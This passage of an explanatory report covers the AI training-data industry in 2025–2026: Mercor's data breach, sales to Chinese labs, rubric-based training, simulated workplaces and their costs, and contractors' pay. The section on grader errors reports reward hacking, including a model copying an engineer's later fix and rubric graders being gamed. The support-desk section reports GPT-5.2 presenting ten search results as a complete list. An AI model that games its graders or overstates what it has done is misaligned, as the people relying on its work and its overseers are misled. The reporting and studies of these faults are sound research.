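In late March 2026, hackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source package that many companies use to connect their software to language models. Mercor was one of those companies, and the attack may have exposed up to 4 terabytes of its internal data, including contractors' personal information.

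Lapsus$, a hacking group, claimed responsibility and posted samples of what it said it had stolen. *Anatomy of Mercor's Data Breach*, an anonymous account, reports that Mercor confirmed the incident but described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected. Mercor would not say whether anyone had taken or misused customers' or contractors' data. Lapsus$ also claimed that Mercor had paid a ransom and that the group was selling the full set of files anyway. No independent source has confirmed either claim, and Lapsus$ has reason to exaggerate because it sells stolen data.

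It therefore remains unclear how much the labs lost. Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that the leak had made training data from "every major lab" available to China and called it a major national security issue. The leak would matter even if it exposed only some of those labs, because a rival with the files could copy a lab's tasks and guess at its plans.

Meta paused its work with Mercor. The pause was reportedly still in force in late July 2026, and there is no confirmation that it has ended. Contractors and others brought several class actions over the breach.

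Mercor's other large customers seem to have stayed. Its run rate reached $2 billion in June, three months after the breach, and it still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in its material for investors that summer. Google had turned away from Scale within days of Meta's investment because of what Meta might learn, but it kept buying from Mercor even though hackers may have been offering Mercor's files for sale.

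The difference makes sense because Mercor could repair a security fault, whereas Meta's stake in Scale would remain. Mercor also had no obvious reason to want its customers' secrets to leak, and the labs may have found it hard to replace its experts in the middle of a project. Still, a lab that chooses a supplier only because no rival owns it could still have its secrets stolen.

### Chinese buyers and Chinese suppliers

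American suppliers were selling to Chinese labs well before the breach. Palazzolo described Appen as increasingly serving Chinese model developers in the first half of 2025. By August 2026 Forbes was reporting that the six largest Chinese labs spent about $500 million a year with American data companies. Roko's Basilisk, a newsletter, traces this figure to two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who based it on market-size estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure is therefore third-hand and gives only a rough idea of scale. If it is about right, Chinese labs accounted for a few per cent of the market.

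Tencent had prepared a request for training data on finance, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves. AfterQuery, a smaller American supplier, had at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Mercor earned about 2% of its second-quarter revenue, or at most about $12 million, from Chinese labs and had hired a manager for the region.

*Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) names Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as suppliers reported to have worked for Chinese labs. Michael McCaul, a Republican member of Congress, said that companies that help military-linked Chinese firms build better AI should not also receive US government contracts. None of the four companies responded to King's requests for comment.

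Mercor nevertheless plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and seek more business there, including from Chinese model developers, according to two people cited in Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. In early December 2026 Ansari and a founder of Scale publicly attacked Mercor over its Chinese sales. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that the company had Chinese customers, but said they accounted for less than 1% of revenue and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. The 1% and the earlier 2% could both be true, since Mercor's other sales grew quickly after the second quarter.

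Mercor's critics compete with it, which is a reason to discount their alarm a little, but the underlying worry is harder to dismiss. A supplier can hire accountants to write new tasks for a Chinese lab without passing on any American lab's files, and its managers will already know from years of American orders which accounting tasks improve a model and how to score them. An American lab can forbid a supplier to resell its data, but cannot easily stop it from getting better at the work.

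Chinese labs can also buy from Chinese suppliers. In September 2026, UniPat, a Chinese supplier less than a year old, was reported to be in talks to raise about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) names Alibaba as the rumoured lead investor, with Tencent and Sequoia China also taking part. UniPat's founder, Li Kuan, previously trained models and prepared training material for Alibaba's Qwen model family. The same article lists Humanlaya and Copula Lab among other young suppliers that investors are pursuing, and puts the Chinese boom about half a year behind Silicon Valley's.

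Prices help explain the interest. People in the industry say a record of how a user worked through a task can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, or about $150 to $440, and a full record of a piece of office work for around 10,000 yuan. At those prices, 10,000 of the cheaper records would cost $1.5 million to $4.4 million. When the founder of one profitable AI application asked a friend at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, where models were heading, the friend suggested giving up the product and selling the data.

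Investors are paying largely for future orders. Osawa's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* describes a Chinese supplier valued at more than thirty times its $30 million in orders. Those orders may not be secure either. 硅星人 reports that model developers have started to check whether purchased data is worth the money by comparing versions of a model trained with and without it. They have blacklisted some suppliers whose data was very poor.

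## From rating answers to expert rubrics and simulated workplaces, 2025 to 2026

While some of Scale's customers were leaving, the labs were changing what they bought. Models trained with RLHF had learned to sound clever but were still too unreliable for much professional work. Software was the exception, because a computer can run a program and check the result. A model can therefore attempt a coding problem thousands of times and learn from the attempts without anyone reading them. A computer can also check answers to mathematics problems with known solutions. OpenAI trained o1, its first "reasoning" model, on both kinds of problem, according to Barber and Denain, who surveyed the trade in training environments for the research group Epoch AI.

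A computer can't test a legal memo by running it, as it can with code. Two good lawyers may write quite different memos about the same lease, and a bad memo can look much like a good one. Labs therefore began paying professionals to write rubrics listing what good work must contain, so that a model could do the checking. They have spent billions of dollars on this, according to Dzieza's *You Could Be Next*, which 硅星人 carries in Chinese translation.

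The change began before Meta's deal. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a speaker from Mercor says the market moved from low-skilled crowd workers to doctors, lawyers and bankers around the start of 2024. Mercor has an interest in presenting itself as part of a new era, but OpenAI had also started looking for more specialised suppliers at least six months before the deal.

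### How a rubric trains a model

Suppose a property lawyer writes a task in which a model must advise a tenant who wants to leave an office lease early. The lawyer also writes a rubric:

- +5 if the memo identifies the clause that lets the tenant leave
- +3 if it gives the deadline for notice
- +2 if it makes a clear recommendation
- −4 if it cites a case that does not exist

The model writes a memo that finds the clause and makes a clear recommendation, but misses the deadline and invents a case. A second model, the grader, checks each criterion and awards 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 points out of 10, for a score of 0.3.

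The model attempts the same task three more times and scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4, so the four attempts average 0.5. Training then makes the model more likely to write memos like the one that scored 0.8, which was 0.3 above average, and less likely to write ones like the first, which was 0.2 below. The memo that scored 0.5 has no effect. This method is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It usually also divides these differences by the spread of the group's scores.

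If every attempt earns the same score, the model learns nothing from the task. Pass-or-fail grading would have failed all four memos and wasted the lawyer's work. The rubric gives partial credit, and the lab can use the rubric to score thousands of memos that the lawyer never sees.

A month after Meta's deal, Scale's own researchers published an early test of the idea, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They used GPT-4o to write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions from reference answers. They then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 16 attempts at each question, with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as grader. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the trained model scored up to 31% higher than one trained on plain marks out of ten. A similar experiment in science brought a gain of up to 7% on a multiple-choice test.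 In the best version, the grader read the rubric and gave a single overall mark, rather than adding up points as in the lease example.

Gunjal and colleagues also compared doctors' rubrics with model-written ones, training on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing on 1,000 others.

| What the grader used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
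| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A doctors' rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |

When a model wrote a rubric from a good reference answer, the rubric was about as useful as the doctors'. This is awkward for companies that charge for experts' time, because writing one good answer may take less time than writing a careful list of criteria. But a rubric the model wrote without the reference answer was barely better than giving the grader that answer and no rubric.

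Running the grader is cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training a small model on about 320 prompts, each with around seven expert-checked criteria, for roughly $12 in grading costs. The model's average score rose modestly, from 0.756 to 0.795, but the gain is probably slightly overstated because the same test prompts were used to pick the best version of the model.

### A simulated support desk

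A rubric suits a single document such as a memo, but much office work involves many small steps in several programs. A model needs somewhere to practise those steps without issuing refunds to real customers. A training environment provides a copy of the software, a starting state (the files and records present at the start), a task, and a verifier that checks whether the model did the task correctly.

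*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated workplace that Surge built. It imitates the support desk of an invented online shop for computer parts. The model has 23 tools for tasks such as searching orders and processing returns. The simulation starts with more than 2,500 linked records, such as customers, orders and warranties, with some of the gaps and conflicting dates found in a real company's files.

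In one task, the model had to find every November order for a product, using a search tool that shows at most ten results at a time. GPT-5.2 searched, got exactly ten orders going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the full list. A careful employee would have guessed that there were more and searched again.

Each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the records, so a mistaken refund in one attempt does not affect the next. A grader model then checks the final answer against an expert's rubric. If a customer's new graphics card keeps failing, for example, one criterion might be that the answer identifies the power supply as too weak.

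Surge trained GLM 4.6, an open Chinese model, on 1,000 of these tasks. The model then met every criterion on 37% of 150 unseen tasks, up from 25% before training. It also improved by 4.5% to 7.4% on three tests that Surge had not built, which suggests that what it learned applies beyond the simulated shop. However, Surge sells training environments and chose which tests to report.

Mercor has built similar workplaces for investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) released 480 tasks with their files and rubrics, and found that the best model completed 24% of them on the first attempt. By the end of the year, Surge had expanded its simulated jobs to tax, law and accounting, according to Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026). Like Scale's testing product, these tests help sell training data.

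### What environments cost and who sells them

Barber and Denain got their prices from 18 people at labs and environment start-ups. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though an especially complex software task can cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack costs about $300,000. By comparison, Scale's listed price for an image annotation was 6 cents.

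One copied application can support hundreds of tasks. If a lab bought the $300,000 copy of Slack and 300 tasks at $1,000 each, it would pay $600,000, or $2,000 per task. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. The largest reported budget is Anthropic's. In September 2025, The Information reported that the lab had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, enough for a million tasks at $1,000 each if it spent nothing on software. The amount Anthropic actually spent is not known.

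A lab pays four to five times as much for exclusive use of an environment as for one the supplier can also sell to others. Labs will therefore pay a good deal to keep their training material from rivals, even when no rival owns the supplier. Some build environments themselves, which keeps the material private and saves the supplier's margin. But copying existing websites is slow, routine programming, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm, says labs have outsourced much of it for this reason.

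Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that labs should pay more for tasks. If a model makes 64 attempts at a task, uses 500,000 tokens in each and costs $15 per million tokens to run, one training run costs $480 per task. Using the task in five runs brings that to $2,400, so a lab that saved a few hundred dollars by buying a badly made task would waste more than it saved. Mechanize sells environments and would benefit from higher prices. A lab's own computing probably costs less than $15 per million tokens, but the argument holds at somewhat lower prices.

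Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing now sell environments as well as older kinds of human data. One founder told Barber and Denain that these companies' main advantage is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a large project faster than a lab could hire. Barber and Denain do not list Scale among these companies, although its researchers have published some of the main studies of rubric training.

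Surge, Scale's largest rival, also worked with Meta, even though Meta owned 49% of Scale. In December 2025, Surge publicly described a test of instruction-following that it had worked on with Wang's group at Meta. Human experts wrote every prompt and rubric, and using those rubrics in training brought a 13% gain. Some of the work may predate the Scale deal.

Mercor had the experts but less of the software, so it bought companies to fill the gap. In February 2026 it acquired Sepal AI, which made training data, tests and environments, according to *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (2026), an announcement by Orrick, the law firm that advised Mercor. On 9 July it announced the purchase of Deeptune, a New York start-up whose software it already used as a customer. Deeptune had copied hundreds of business applications, from spreadsheets to the sales software Salesforce. Foody (2026) wrote in *Mercor to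 acquire Deeptune* that Mercor's experts would write the tasks and verifiers while Deeptune built the software around them. The purchase could also improve Mercor's thin margins, because it can sell a copied application more than once but has to pay an expert for each new task.

Foody had also invested his own money in Deeptune. He joined its $43 million funding round in March, nearly four months before the purchase, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026). Foody told Lazarus that a future purchase was "in a lot of ways the main motivation" for the investment (*AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, 2026).

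Dina pointed to a possible conflict of interest. Foody owned shares in Deeptune and stood to gain from a high price, even though his duty as Mercor's chief executive was to seek a low one. His Mercor shares were worth billions on paper, so overpaying would probably have cost him more than he gained. The companies did not disclose the price, so it is hard for outsiders to check whether Mercor overpaid.

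Foody also told Lazarus that Mercor was already the market leader in environments and that every frontier lab had expanded its work with Mercor since the March data breach. The second claim cannot be right if it includes Meta, whose pause was reportedly still in effect later that month.

### When the grader is wrong

If a grader rejects good work, training pushes the model away from a correct method. If it accepts bad work, the model gets better at whatever got past the grader, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look ahead in the project's history and copy the fix an engineer later made. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality in an environment.

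Rubrics have the same weakness. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, another study from Scale, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three frontier models checked the graders' decisions. When the weak grader newly credited the model with meeting a criterion, the panel rejected the decision 39% of the time near the start of training and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. A common mistake was to give full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion.

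Gunjal and colleagues used the same weak grader to train their medical model and to score it on HealthBench, so their 31% gain may overstate how much the answers improved. The smaller gain in science is more convincing because it came from multiple-choice questions.

A strong grader could not make up for a poor rubric. Judges who compared answers without seeing the rubric preferred the original model to the trained one on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grader errors. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. The rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' study gave points for including content and deducted none for mistakes, so training did little to reward leaving anything out. A penalty like the one for invented cases in the lease example might have helped.

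Even code is harder to check than the labs' enthusiasm for it suggests. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 coding problems, uses tests to check whether a model's code fixes a bug. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems and found material faults in 59.4% of them. One problem's tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so a model could fix the bug and still fail.

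The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty problems are likely to be more common among those that a good model keeps failing. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share is higher if some of the other 362 are faulty too.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, but human reviewers also found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests loose enough to pass incomplete work.

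Both benchmarks took their problems from existing software projects, whose tests were written to check one particular change rather than every possible solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to build tests from scratch. That should mean more work for data suppliers, but paying an expert does not guarantee a good test. The founder of one environment company told Barber and Denain that finding experts was not that hard, but managing them and controlling quality was. A researcher at one of the newer labs raised the problem of contractors getting a chatbot to do the work.

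### The experts' working conditions

Katya, the writer whose Mercor project stopped after two days, had worked as a freelance journalist and then in content marketing, much of which AI had since automated. She found Mercor through a LinkedIn ad for copywriting paying at least $45 an hour. She enjoyed the work and was saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat when the project was cancelled. "No warning, no security, nothing," she said, in the Chinese translation.

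A few days later, on a Sunday evening, Mercor emailed her an offer for another project. An introductory video call would begin 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Having just lost one job without warning, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

Katya never learned which lab she was working for or why it cancelled the work, but labs have ordinary reasons to stop suddenly. A task is useful only while a model sometimes fails it, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding tasks once a model passes them about 70% of the time. If the model improves quickly or the lab's priorities change, hundreds of people can lose their work on the same day, so their pay has to compensate them for this risk as well as their time.

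Mercor advertised average pay of $86 an hour in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). By August it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, as The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports. That is about $133 each a day, or roughly an hour and a half at the advertised rate. Some contractors work full-time, but the average suggests that for many the work is closer to occasional freelancing than to a job.

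### Whether environments will replace human feedback

Investors in environments tend to describe them as a replacement for older kinds of human data. *Investing in Deeptune*, by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), describes a move away from "static, human-annotated datasets". Foody argues that experts will have to write the tasks and verifiers for every profession, and that training AI agents is becoming one of the largest categories of work in the economy. Both a16z and Foody have a commercial interest in the views they put forward.

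There is some evidence that labs will need fewer experts. *AgentMercury* (2026) describes 4,783 simulated businesses, generated by AI across 14 industries. Training in them raised a small model's score from 12.3 to 15.7 on a test of office tasks and from 45.9 to 56.0 on a mathematics competition. The larger gain in mathematics suggests that the model learned to work through problems more carefully, rather than learning much about business. In finance, *FinAutoRubric* (2026) reports that AI-written rubrics reproduced 41% to 81% of experts' criteria, including the expected values, on three tests. The lowest figure is partly due to the experts' rubrics for that test, which included many facts that the questions had not asked for.

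These results are less useful to a frontier lab than they look, because Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o to write rubrics for a much weaker model. A lab training its best model needs tasks that model fails, and usually has no stronger model to supply the answers. Experts may also be better than AI models at predicting serious mistakes. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the AI-written criteria describing errors to avoid, the trained model's score did not change. They suggested that writing such criteria well often takes human intuition and experience.

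Some work may not suit rubrics. In an August 2026 post listed by Plushcap, a site that tracks companies' posts, Edwin Chen of Surge wrote that "you can't rubric your way from 'correct' to 'great'". Chen has a commercial interest in saying so, because he sells human judgement, but labs do still pay for that judgement directly. Katya's second project was ordinary rating work, in which she judged whether a chatbot had followed instructions and used the right tone with people who seemed to be practising their English.

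An expert's rubric can score thousands of attempts, so each attempt needs far less human time than it did when people compared answers by hand. But each task takes hours to write, and labs need harder ones as their models improve. So far the work of writing new tasks seems to outweigh the time saved on scoring, at least at Mercor, where daily payments to contractors rose from about $2 million in January 2026 to more than $4 million in August. Some of that increase may have come from work that other suppliers lost.
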